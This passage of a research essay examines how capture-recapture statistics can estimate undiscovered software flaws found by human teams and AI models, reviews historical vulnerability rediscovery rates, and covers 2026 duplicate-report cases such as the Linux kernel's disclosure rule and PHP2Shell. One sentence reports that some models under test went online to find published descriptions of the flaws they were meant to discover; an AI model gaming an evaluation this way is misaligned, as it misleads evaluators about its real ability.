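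Luck isn't a serious obstacle with lists this long. The human teams would share seven or more flaws about 5% of the time in world A, and six or fewer about 10% of the time in world B. Differences in difficulty are a bigger problem, because human lists also overlap more when some flaws are merely easier for everyone to find. In world C, people can find all 3,000 flaws, but each team has a 12% chance of finding each of 700 easier ones and a 0.7% chance for each of the other 2,300.

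| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws humans can never find | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Found by one human team | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Found by the AI | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Shared by a human team and the AI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shared by two human teams | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Found by ten human teams together | 863 | 651 | 661 |
| Found by fifty human teams together | 2,449 | 995 | 1,380 |

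The second human team's results rule out world A but don't distinguish world B from world C. A third team wouldn't help, since all three teams would have about one flaw in common in either world. Even ten teams would find nearly the same number of flaws in both. The difference becomes clear only at around fifty teams, when human teams have almost stopped finding new flaws in world B but are still finding them in world C.

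Deep insight is the extreme case of heterogeneity, in which the human rate for some flaws is zero or practically zero. Overlap data from a few teams can't distinguish a rate of zero from a very low one, so an evaluator has to assume how human rates vary between flaws. The answer depends on that assumption and on the budget. In world C, a team would need about 100 times its original effort to have an even chance of finding one of the harder flaws. If the original search took two expert-years, that would mean 200 expert-years for a single flaw. Most people would call that unrealistic, and world C would then count as deep insight too.

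Human testers can differ widely in what they find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals look for ways into a university network of about 8,000 machines. The ten submitted 69 valid reports of 49 different flaws. Most of the testers found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws had only one or two finders each. These figures mean that at least 37 of the 49 had a single finder, and Chao's formula then implies at least 60 more flaws that such testers could have found but didn't. The overlap may have been small because the network was so large that testers looked at different machines.

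Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same network, so their study has the right design for comparing the overlap among humans with the overlap between humans and AI. But the best agent had only nine valid findings, too few to support firm conclusions. The study also looked at weaknesses in a running network, which may differ from flaws in heavily audited source code.

### Models for three or more lists

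Statisticians usually analyse three or more lists with log-linear models. With two human lists and one AI list, every flaw falls into one of eight groups, depending on which lists it appears on. The evaluator can count every group except the eighth, which contains the flaws that nobody found.

A log-linear model describes the logarithm of each group's expected size as a sum of terms. One term sets the overall scale, three describe how much each finder found, and three more describe how strongly each pair of lists is linked. These seven terms use up all seven counts. An eighth term would allow the link between two lists to depend on whether a flaw is on the third, but no data remain to estimate it, so the model leaves it out. In other words, the model assumes that the two human lists are linked just as strongly among flaws the AI found as among flaws it missed. The size of the unseen group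 is then

n000 = (n111 × n100 × n010 × n001) / (n110 × n101 × n011)

where the three digits show whether a flaw is on the first human list, the second human list and the AI's list.

In world B, we would expect 1 flaw on all three lists, 9 on each pair of lists but not the third, 81 on each human list only, and 281 on the AI's list only. The formula gives 2,529 unseen flaws, which, added to the 471 on the lists, makes exactly 3,000. The model also gets the right total in worlds A and C. It measures how strongly the two human lists are linked, but not whether they are linked because some flaws are unreachable, some are easier to find, or the teams share tools.

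The model's total is right only because the AI finds every flaw with the same probability. Suppose world B had 20,000 flaws beyond human reach instead of 2,000, and the AI found 1% of them instead of 10%. It would still find 200, and all seven counts would be the same. The model would again estimate 3,000 flaws, although the program has 21,000. Adding lists allows the model to include more terms, but flaws on no list are still uncounted, so there is always one more term than the data can estimate. Theodoro cites a general result that the number of unseen flaws can't be determined without an assumption that the data can't test.

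### Why repeated runs are not independent samples

AI runs are far cheaper than human teams, so an evaluator might use several runs of one model as the separate lists. But even if the random choices in each run are independent, a flaw that is hard for the model to find in one run is just as hard in the next. The estimated total is therefore too low unless the model is equally likely to find every flaw. A flaw that the model never finds has no effect on the counts, so the estimate doesn't include it.

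The clearest evidence comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They ran 24 combinations of model and harness twice each on about 150 files of a real program whose flaws weren't public. Together, the 48 runs found 265 confirmed security flaws. Applying the two-sample formula to each combination's two runs gives an estimate below 265 in all 24 cases. Here are five of them:

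| Model | First run | Second run | Found in both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 137 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 62 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 62 | 47 | 90 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 |

GLM-5.3 has the highest estimate of all 24. The program had at least eleven times as many flaws as Gemma's estimate, even though Gemma's second run found everything its first run had found, which would normally suggest a nearly complete search. The estimates are better read as rough lower bounds on what each model could find with that harness and prompt. GLM-5.3's two runs found 160 different flaws, so further runs would probably have found at least a few more.

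Using different models as the lists is better, but still not ideal. Only 38 of the 265 flaws (14%) were found by exactly one model. The Good-Turing estimate is that a similar 25th model, with about 90 finds, would add only one or two new flaws. The search therefore looks almost complete, but only for similar models given the same prompt. Other parts of the study used different prompts and reviewed discarded reports, and they turned up 65 more confirmed findings, counting ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

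Models from different developers may also share blind spots. *QuiLL* (2025) reports that several older models could detect and explain largely the same known flaws, and that none of them explained some of the others. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on four WordPress plugins, each with one publicly known flaw. Each model was given five prompts, three times each, for every plugin, and none of the 90 runs on Responsive Lightbox found its flaw. If those runs had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the result would rule out a success rate above about 3%. But the runs came from only six models, and another model might find the flaw easily.

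Consistent answers can also be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer in all three attempts for 95% of the combinations of plugin and prompt, more than any other model, but it also had the most consistent misses. Two Qwen models did so only half the time. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), by the internet company Cloudflare, reports that one run of an early audit tool found only about half the bugs that several runs found, and those tended to be simpler. Repeating runs is a good way to find more flaws, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many remain.

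### What a model and a static analyser each find

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, measured the repeatability of AI findings and compared them with those of a static analyser, a program that checks source code by fixed rules and gives the same result every time. Researchers at Snyk, which sells the analyser, ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications in which the analyser had reported 44 flaws.

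When a configuration found one of the analyser's flaws, it usually found it in every run. Across all five configurations, 134 of 158 such finds appeared in all five runs. The models' other reports were much less stable, with 80 of 161 appearing in only one run and 22 in all five. But part of this difference comes from how Tal and colleagues matched the reports. A model got credit for one of the analyser's flaws if it named the right type, even in the wrong file. Two of the other reports counted as the same only if they agreed on the type, the file and the line. A model that described the same flaw at two different lines would therefore seem to have made two unstable reports.

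Claude Opus 4.6, at its medium setting, repeated all 25 of its matches in every run. A capture-recapture estimate would therefore be that it had missed nothing, but on average it missed about a third of the flaws the analyser found. The misses were concentrated in certain types of flaw. Every configuration always found the command injection flaws, which let an attacker run commands on the server. Opus 4.6 found only 8% of the places where a program failed to limit its use of resources, and no configuration found much more than half of the flaws that let users reach forbidden files. Tal and colleagues noticed that a model often reported one example of a repeated mistake and overlooked the rest.

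A finding that appears in every run can still be false. In one application, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, but the function only printed the query and never sent it to a database. In another application, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that the analyser had missed, and this one was probably real. Snyk has a commercial interest in showing that models need an analyser alongside them, and it used its own product's output as the reference. Still, the models and the analyser differed in what they missed, which is useful evidence that finders of different kinds make better samples than two runs of one model. This doesn't make their lists independent, because a flaw that is easy for a model to find may also be easy for an analyser to find.

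### Attempts to estimate what AI has missed

Aggarwal and Singh argue that AI reveals a much larger population of flaws, based on a hypothetical example in which AI finds 800 flaws and then 720. Even if those counts were real, chance would typically shift the drop of 80 by about 39 in either direction, which would move the estimate of 8,000 flaws to as low as about 5,400 or as high as about 15,600.

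We would learn something about human searches from real counts of this kind. If all flaws were equally easy for people to find, they would find a larger share of the 320 in the human example with more effort. An estimate of 8,000 would imply that the human teams had little or no chance of finding most of the flaws. But Aggarwal and Singh attribute the gap to the "limited reach" of earlier approaches, which could mean either that nobody had searched for the flaws or that they could not be found.

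The removal method has another problem with AI, because models tend to stop after a few finds. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues call this count bias in *MultiVulnBench*. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which tested older models, Qwen2.5-32B found an average of 1.31 flaws in C files that contained nine, and 1.07 in files that contained five. If someone repaired the flaws it found in the nine-flaw files and ran the model again, it would probably find about 1.23 more per file. The removal formula would then give about 21 flaws per file instead of nine. This estimate is too high because stopping early makes the second catch nearly as large as the first, which would normally indicate a much larger number of flaws.

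Hirashima's *VSAT* (2026) applies capture-recapture directly to AI audits. According to Theodoro, it estimates how complete a web application audit is by treating each of several "lenses", or ways of auditing, as a separate sample. Lenses that each look for a different type of flaw would make the estimate too high, while lenses that share one model's blind spots would make it too low. Theodoro also cites Kansal (2026), who used language models to count labelling errors in data. The resulting intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

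Theodoro's own study of AI agents' logs is the most careful test of when such estimates work. Two of its logs came from similar monitoring systems that failed at the same time. Using only those two, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in just 10 of 277 runs, compared with 269 when Theodoro added a record of the changes the agents had left behind. Two runs of one model are like the two monitoring logs, because they tend to miss the same things. Theodoro derives six conditions for a reliable estimate, and each has a counterpart for flaws:

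| Condition for agent logs | Counterpart for lists of flaws |
|---|---|
| No counter numbers every action | Nobody has a complete list of the flaws |
| Entries for the same action can be matched exactly | A clear rule decides when two reports describe one flaw |
| At least two logs record each kind of action item by item | At least two finders search each part of the code and report flaws separately |
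| One log is of a different kind | One finder works differently, such as a human team beside several AI runs |
| The different log is as likely to show actions that the similar logs lost as any others | People are as likely to find the flaws that every AI run missed as the flaws that AI found |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | The interval allows for a finder missing whole files or groups of related flaws |

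The fifth condition is the hardest to meet for flaws. In Theodoro's experiment, the record of changes showed 59.6% of the actions missing from both monitoring logs and 60.4% of the others, so the condition held well on average. It held because the outages had little to do with which actions were under way. A model, however, misses subtle flaws more often than obvious ones, and people probably do too, so an estimate from AI and human lists is more likely to be too low than too high, provided that the other conditions hold.

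The data can't test this condition, so an evaluator can report a range of estimates instead, as Theodoro did after seeing the main results. In the example of 100 human finds and 300 AI finds, the estimated total would range from about 1,700 to 5,600 if being on the AI's list could multiply a flaw's odds of being on the human list by anything from 0.5 to 2.

### What an evaluator has to record

Measuring the overlap first requires the full list of findings from each finder. A company that publishes only its AI's new finds leaves out the overlap. The lists should also include reports that a model discarded, because a strict filter can make a model seem unable to find flaws that it did find. For half of their runs, Galea Curmi and Wilde reviewed 1,232 reports that the models had rejected as wrong, and 680 were right. Many of these duplicated reports that the same run had kept, but in 455 cases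 a run had discarded a real finding that it hadn't reported elsewhere.

The evaluator also has to write down the matching rule before comparing the lists. Galea Curmi and Wilde counted reports as one flaw if a single repair would fix them, and Cloudflare uses a similar test. Cloudflare found matching reports so difficult at scale that it gave the job to separate AI agents. When the overlap is small, small matching errors can change the estimate a lot. In the example, a looser rule that raised the number of shared flaws from 10 to 15 would lower the estimate from 3,000 to 2,000, while a stricter rule that lowered the number to 5 would raise the estimate to 6,000. In one of Theodoro's environments, 95% of intervals contained the true count when agents' actions were matched by exact labels, but 40% did when they were matched by their effects.

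A shared time limit isn't enough to compare the effort behind human and AI findings. Lin and colleagues asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours, but one AI agent stopped within 20 minutes and another after just under two hours. The time people spent actively typing didn't correlate with their success, partly because some started automated scans and came back later for the results. A useful record would include the time and cost of each find, the number of runs, the tools each finder used, and whether anyone had access to earlier reports. In preliminary tests by Neef and colleagues, some models went online and found the published descriptions of the flaws they were supposed to discover. Such copying would increase the overlap with a human list but wouldn't be evidence of the model's ability to search.

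Finally, the evaluator needs to know which version and which parts of the code each finder searched. World B's counts would also arise if both human teams had read only the same third of the program, which held 1,000 of its 3,000 flaws. The AI would then have 200 finds in code that no person had looked at, which is broad search. With a record of the files searched, the evaluator could compare the lists for that third alone. There, the AI would have 100 finds and share 10 with each human team, so the human–AI estimate would fall to 1,000, matching the human-only estimate. If the human teams had read the whole program, the estimates would still be 3,000 and 1,000, and the gap would have to come from differences in how hard the flaws are for people to find.

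## How often people found the same flaw before AI

For years before AI was used to find software flaws, researchers collected cases in which two people independently reported the same one. Such cases can be treated as a small capture-recapture experiment, in which the overlap between searches helps estimate the total number of flaws. The published rates of duplicate discovery are the baseline for judging duplicate reports today. They range from about 2% to 22%, largely because the researchers counted different things over different lengths of time.

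### The bet behind a secret flaw

A spy agency that discovers a flaw can tell the software's maker, who will repair it, or keep quiet and use it to break into other people's computers. Keeping quiet puts the agency's own citizens, who run the same software, at risk if someone hostile finds the flaw too. In the United States, officials from several agencies weigh this choice in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough.

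*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, gives arguments for and against disclosing a flaw. If others seldom find the same flaw, either attackers have plenty of other flaws to use or this one is very hard to find, so disclosing it protects the public only a little. But an attacker who did find it could do so much damage that even a small chance of this might justify fixing it.

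An agency that keeps many flaws secret is likely to have some rediscovered, even if the chance for each one is low. If it holds 50 flaws and each has a 5.7% chance of rediscovery in a year, which is the best-known estimate, it should expect others to find about three a year. There is a 95% chance that they will find at least one in that time.

In 2004, Rescorla questioned the value of finding security holes, arguing in part that the supply of flaws was practically unlimited, so rediscovery was rare enough to ignore. On this view, even well-meaning researchers do harm when they report flaws, because the resulting patches alert attackers to flaws they would never have found, and many users install patches late or not at all.

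### Duplicate reports to software makers

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) tested Rescorla's assumption on Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. The bulletins describe 288 flaws and credit someone outside Microsoft with reporting 182 of them. Ozment counted a flaw as rediscovered only if at least one of the people credited had confirmed, in a published report or by email, that they had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws, 14 (7.7%) met this test.

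The count covers only the time between the first report and the patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. Microsoft usually released a patch in less than three months, but half of the 14 rediscovered flaws had gone without one for more than 110 days, and in one case the second report came over two years after the first. If Microsoft had patched faster, the same finders would probably have reported fewer duplicates. Ozment thinks 7.7% is too low, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone who reported a flaw after the first person.

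*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the bounties that Google and Mozilla pay to outsiders who report flaws in their browsers. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. According to CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, the study found that more than one party had independently discovered 15 of 668 Chrome flaws, or 2.25%, and reported similar rates for Firefox. Another summary of the study gives a mean of 4.6% for Chrome, presumably because it averages differently.

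### A private stockpile

The 5.7% estimate comes from flaws that their finders kept secret. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, programs that attack a computer through a flaw, from a private group they call BUSBY. The records cover 2002 to 2016. They counted a collision when someone outside the group found the flaw and made it public, which happened to about 40% of the exploits over the whole period.

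A group that uses exploits would regularly discard the dead ones, so Ablon and Bogart also divided the period into years. For each year, they removed the exploits that had already died and calculated what share of the rest died that year. The median share was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% when they used 90-day periods instead.

These medians probably make secrets look safer than they were. The yearly values varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, and a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were. The problem is worse for shorter periods, because many contain no collisions. The median for 30-day periods was zero, although the group was clearly still losing exploits.

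Another analysis in the same report implies a rate more than twice as high. Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits stayed secret, using 127 that had a known discovery date and were confirmed to be either still secret or public. They estimated that half became public within about 5.07 years, and that the average life expectancy was 6.9 years. If 5.76% had become public each year, it would have taken nearly 12 years for half to do so. For half to become public in 5.07 years, the rate would have to be about 13% a year.

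Part of the gap probably comes from which exploits each analysis included. The yearly rates also cover exploits of unknown status and ones that stopped working when programmers rewrote the code, which add to the total without adding collisions. The survival analysis leaves these out, which could make 13% too high if most of the unknown ones were still secret. The true rate for this stockpile may lie between the two estimates, but people nearly always quote the lower one. Lbath and colleagues cite it when describing the common practice of giving maintainers 90 days to publish a fix, on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in that time.

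The blogger hboeck objected that nobody could know how many of the group's flaws outsiders had discovered without seeing the flaws that everyone else in the business kept secret. This is a serious problem for the government's bet because the data leave out the rediscoveries that harm the public most, those in which a hostile government finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. When a researcher finds the flaw and publishes it, the agency loses its exploit, but the flaw gets fixed.

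### A larger count and its correction

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) collected flaw reports from four widely used pieces of software. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017) announced the first version in July, when the dataset had more than 4,300 flaws and the estimated rediscovery rate was 15% to 20% within a year.

The paper drew criticism, and Herr and colleagues found a mistake when they rechecked the data. They had relied on the "duplicate" labels in the bug tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, but Google's automatic fuzzing system had generated many of these duplicates, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw more than once. For the October revision, the team went through the duplicates by hand and kept only those with two different finders. The fuzzing system could still count as one of the two if the other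 was an outsider. They also restricted the Chrome data to stable releases and kept only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, an encryption library, where they also kept medium ones.

| Software | Years | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
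| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each, but it didn't change the overall conclusion that rediscovery was more common than earlier researchers had thought.

Herr and colleagues did withdraw their most striking claim. The July version had combined the rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency (NSA) was holding, and suggested that rediscovered NSA flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days that people caught attackers using each year. The revision drops this calculation because outsiders don't know how the agency's flaws differ from ordinary ones. A leak of NSA tools offers a very small sample. Someone else had already discovered one of five serious flaws in the leak in use and patched it, which is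 compatible with a true rate of anything from under 1% to about 70%.

### Why the figures differ

Chrome's 10.8% and RAND's 5.76% are not directly comparable, although Herr and colleagues describe both as rates within a year. A Chrome flaw stays in the count only until Google publishes a patch, whereas a secret flaw has no such limit. Second finders had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws after one month, 9.5% after three months and only 10.2% after a year. The rate probably levelled off mostly because Google had fixed the flaws, so people could no longer rediscover them or had no reason to report them. If the first month's pace had continued for a year, the total would have been about 58%. That estimate is too high, because second finders tend to report the easiest flaws first, but the rate for a flaw that nobody fixes could be well above 10.8%.

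Differences in repair times may also explain part of the variation between programs. Someone affiliated with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects can publish a patch within seven days of a report. That leaves almost no time for someone else to report the same flaw, so OpenSSL's duplicate rate of 3.5% isn't evidence that its flaws are harder to find than Chrome's.

The measured rediscovery rate also depends on the stage at which people find a flaw. Browser makers give testers development versions, such as nightly builds, before they publish the stable version that most people use. Developers often fix flaws in nightly builds immediately, before anyone else can find them. Herr and colleagues left such flaws out of their Firefox data, and counting them would probably have lowered the rate. Duplicate reports from the two browsers suggest that finding and fixing flaws does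 make attackers' searches harder, and that bug hunters would help more if they spent more time on development versions. If they did, the measured rate might fall even though people were searching harder. A simulation that Moussouris and Siegel presented in 2015 gave a rediscovery rate of 9% for immature code and under 1% for well-tested code, though Herr and colleagues note that no paper describes its method.

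Many real duplicates leave no record. In 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a severe flaw that had been in OpenSSL for years, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so the 3.5% leaves out even this famous case. People at several companies and open-source projects told Herr and colleagues that internal fixes often go unrecorded too. The count can also be too high, because some bounty hunters submit the same flaw under several names.

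Different groups also look for different flaws. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could turn into reliable exploits, while a bounty programme attracts many people to the same product and pays for any serious flaw. In Chromium and Firefox, outside bug hunters, the makers' own security teams and attackers find significantly different types of flaws. Two bounty hunters are therefore more likely to find the same flaw than a bounty hunter and a spy agency are. A handful of exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The sellers may have been searching where more people were looking, but the sample is too small to tell.

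Finders influence one another even when they never talk. Ozment lists several reasons why two people might find the same flaw at about the same time. They may use the same tools, or the part of the program that matters for security may be small. When someone describes a new class of mistake, others look for more examples of it. Fashions in targets have the same effect. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in image-processing libraries. In a later example from Herr and colleagues, two well-known researchers reported a series of flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, which showed anyone following their work that it was a good place to look. Ozment's *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* identifies the assumption that discoveries are independent as one of the main faults of existing models.

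### What more searching would do to the rate

A yearly rate is easier to use as a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that someone finds a flaw that has stayed secret so far. If others find a share q of secret flaws each year, the yearly hazard is

h = −ln(1 − q)

and the chance that they find a particular flaw within t years is

1 − exp(−ht) = 1 − (1 − q)^t

This is the earlier search formula, with h standing for all other finders' work in a year. For q = 5.7%, the hazard is about 0.059, and the chance of rediscovery over five years is about 25%.

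If the other finders do ten times as much work, the hazard of rediscovery is ten times as high, so one year of searching has the same effect as ten years did before. The chance of rediscovery in a year rises from 5.7% to 44%, or from 13% to 75% using the rate from RAND's survival analysis. Both figures assume purely broad search, meaning that the new finders divide their attention among flaws in the same proportions as the old ones.

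They also assume that all flaws are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that a tenth of the flaws in a stockpile are easy, with a 50% chance of rediscovery in a year, and the rest are hard, with a 0.8% chance. The average is still 5.7%, but extra effort raises it much more slowly:

| Search effort | Found within a year if all flaws are equally hard | Found within a year if a tenth are easy |
|---|---|---|
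| Same as before | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 2 times | 11% | 9% |
| 10 times | 44% | 17% |
| 100 times | 99.7% | 60% |

In the second case, more effort adds little for the easy flaws because they were already likely to be found. Tenfold effort raises the chance of finding a hard flaw from 0.8% to only about 8%. Any mix of easier and harder flaws gives lower results than equally hard flaws with the same starting average.

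If AI only adds effort directed the same way as people's, collisions should therefore become more common for both easy and hard flaws, but a tenfold increase in effort should not push the yearly rate above 44%. A higher rate would mean that effort had grown more than tenfold, or that the new finders were concentrating on the same flaws as the old ones. If AI effort went only into flaws that people practically never find, the flaws in a human-built stockpile would stay secret as long as before. A system could do both kinds of search at once, so a rise in collisions would be evidence of more searching but wouldn't rule out deep insight.

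An evaluator can also estimate effort from the collision rate. If the yearly rate for a comparable stockpile rose from 5.7% to 20%, effort must have grown at least 3.8 times, assuming it was equally directed. With the mixture in the table, it would have to grow about 15 times. The two rates are comparable only if they use the same definition and time window. An evaluator would learn very little from comparing a month of today's duplicate bounty reports with RAND's yearly rate for secret exploits.

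### What a high or low rate says about difficulty

A low rediscovery rate does not prove that flaws are hard to find. The rate could also be low because few people were looking, or because they were looking somewhere else. If a second finder is equally likely to find every flaw and finds 5.7% of them, that finder will rediscover about 5.7% of the first finder's list whether the program has a hundred flaws or a hundred thousand.

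High rates are ambiguous too. Ablon and Bogart note that even deeply buried flaws could collide often if researchers all use the same techniques.

Rediscovery rates also cover only flaws that somebody has already found, which are easier to find than average. In the earlier example, two teams each had a 50% chance of finding each of 100 easy flaws and a 1% chance of finding each of 900 hard ones. The second team would rediscover about 43% of the first team's finds, although it had only a 6% chance of finding the average flaw in the program. If both teams' chance of finding each easy flaw rose to 80%, the rediscovery rate would rise to 72%, but their chance of finding each hard flaw would still be 1%.

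The browser and Android data show signs of this clustering. About 20% of the rediscovered flaws in Chrome had two or more duplicates, as did around 30% of those in Firefox and Android, and one flaw in the dataset had eleven. If all flaws within each program had been equally easy to find and all reports independent, these shares would have been about 6% for Chrome, 7% for Firefox and 12% for Android. Some of the excess may come from slow repairs or from people using several names, but the most likely explanation is that people kept finding the same easy or fashionable flaws.

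Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that more than one finder had reported 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity categories. An average over all reports would therefore overstate how often people rediscover the most severe flaws. These flaws may be harder to find, or makers may fix them faster.

Clustering should also make the hazard fall over time, because the easy flaws lose their secrecy first and the hard ones remain. A quarter of BUSBY's exploits were dead after about 1.5 years, slightly sooner than the two years a constant hazard would imply. Otherwise, Ablon and Bogart found that a constant hazard fitted their data reasonably well. Perhaps a group that chooses flaws for their value as weapons collects flaws of similar difficulty. The number of people searching may also have grown between 2002 and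 2016, which would have raised the hazard for the remaining hard flaws and hidden some of the decline.

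## Duplicate reports since AI tools spread

If AI has multiplied the effort that goes into finding flaws, two finders should now report the same flaw more often than before. The best-known earlier estimate is that outsiders found about 5.7% of a secret stockpile of vulnerabilities each year. Since April 2026, maintainers of several large projects have said that duplicate reports are becoming more common. Almost all of their evidence is testimony, and there seems to be no published rate for 2026 that is comparable with the older ones.

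### The Linux kernel's rule

Many projects place a reported flaw under embargo, which means keeping it secret until a fix is ready. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley of the cloud-software project OpenStack asked other maintainers whether this still made sense. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes an unending flood of reports from people who search for flaws with language models. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything these people reported.

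Another participant in the discussion replied that several independent groups using language models had reported the same flaw while it was under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026), a senior Linux kernel maintainer, added that different groups were sending the kernel team duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

The kernel developers then based a rule on this experience. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed on 6 May that any security bug found by AI should count as public. Two days later Tarreau (2026) supplied the wording in *Documentation*. The developers merged the new documentation on 15 May, according to Larabel (2026) in *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation For What Qualifies As A Security Bug*. Anyone who used AI to identify a bug must now treat it as public, even if they have good reason to think nobody else knows of it, according to the Linux kernel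 documentation's *Security bugs*. The stated reason is that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Reporters should still keep any working demonstration private unless a maintainer asks for it.

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports similar views among the maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that translate internet names into addresses.

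The kernel's security team sees every report sent to its private list, so it is well placed to notice duplicates. But the team gives no counts, and "systematically" could mean half of all AI-found bugs or a twentieth. The team may also overestimate how common duplicates are, because they are irritating and therefore memorable. Torvalds admitted that an overflowing inbox might have influenced the proposal.

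Some duplicate reports arrive after a bug has been publicly fixed, so they don't show that anyone else would have found it while it was secret. In a release announcement reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" and of maintainers spending their time replying that someone fixed the bug a week or a month ago. The kernel's documentation describes reports of already-fixed bugs as a significant part of the total, but nobody has said how large.

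The rule is also broader than Torvalds's argument, which was about "more or less standard AI tools" and excluded efforts on the scale of a nation state. The final text applies to every AI system, including restricted models that few people can use. If a hundred people run the same public model on the kernel, we can infer little from their duplicate reports about what a much stronger private model finds.

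One developer, Peisach (2026), objected to this reasoning in *Documentation*. Peisach agreed that in theory anyone could find such a bug, but pointed out that this is true of every bug in open-source code, whether or not the finder used AI, and that announcing a bug draws attention to something few people may know about. The same-day duplicates that maintainers received show that other people had already found some of these flaws, which answers the objection for those flaws but not for the rest.

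### PHP2Shell

The best-documented case of duplicate reports in 2026 involves PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released fixes for two related flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives a frank history of them. The main flaw was in how PHP handles running out of memory. If this happened at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

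Calif, a security firm, reported the flaw on 11 August, and the Foundation says that OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, another security firm, reported it on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) dates OpenAI's report to 18 September, which is when the Foundation says OpenAI sent further ways to attack the flaw. All three therefore reported it within 13 days if the Foundation's date for OpenAI is right, or within 38 days if the paper's is.

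Attackers may have known about it too. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the flaws' identification numbers leaked.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
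| 30 July | Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports the flaw; OpenAI does too, by the Foundation's dates |
| 24 August | Wiz sends its report |
| 18 September | OpenAI sends further ways to attack |
| 17 October | First attempted attacks |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The identification numbers leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes, a day early |

The attempts on 17 October could mean that an attacker had found the flaw independently. But several research teams, PHP's developers and the distributors preparing the fix already knew about it, so somebody could have leaked it. Attacks after the leak or the fix are evidence of how quickly people use a published flaw, and don't count as collisions. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes decoy servers that received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix, roughly seven hours after the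 leak. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) reports that one security company had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October.

The research teams weren't fully independent. Calif was auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software, so it is safer to count Calif and OpenAI as one finder and Wiz as another. Moussouris also describes a fourth discovery, by the security company Chainguard. Dan Lorenc, who runs the company, said that a researcher had mentioned a coming PHP bug and that his team found the same flaws that night with a leading AI model. This shows how easy the remaining search had become, but the discovery was hardly independent, because the team already knew which program to search and that there was something serious to find.

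Two finders are still more than we would expect for a typical flaw before AI. The fix came 71 days after Calif's report, and at the old rate a flaw would have had only about a 1% chance of a second finder in that time. But people wrote about PHP2Shell partly because several teams had found it, so it isn't a random example. Among thousands of flaws with similar embargoes, even a 1% chance would produce dozens of duplicate discoveries.

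### What people had already found in PHP

People had nearly discovered PHP2Shell two years before. In 2024, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem while fixing an issue that the security firm Quarkslab had reported after auditing PHP's core. The security team thought an attack might be possible, but nobody could construct one, and every proposed fix had serious drawbacks.

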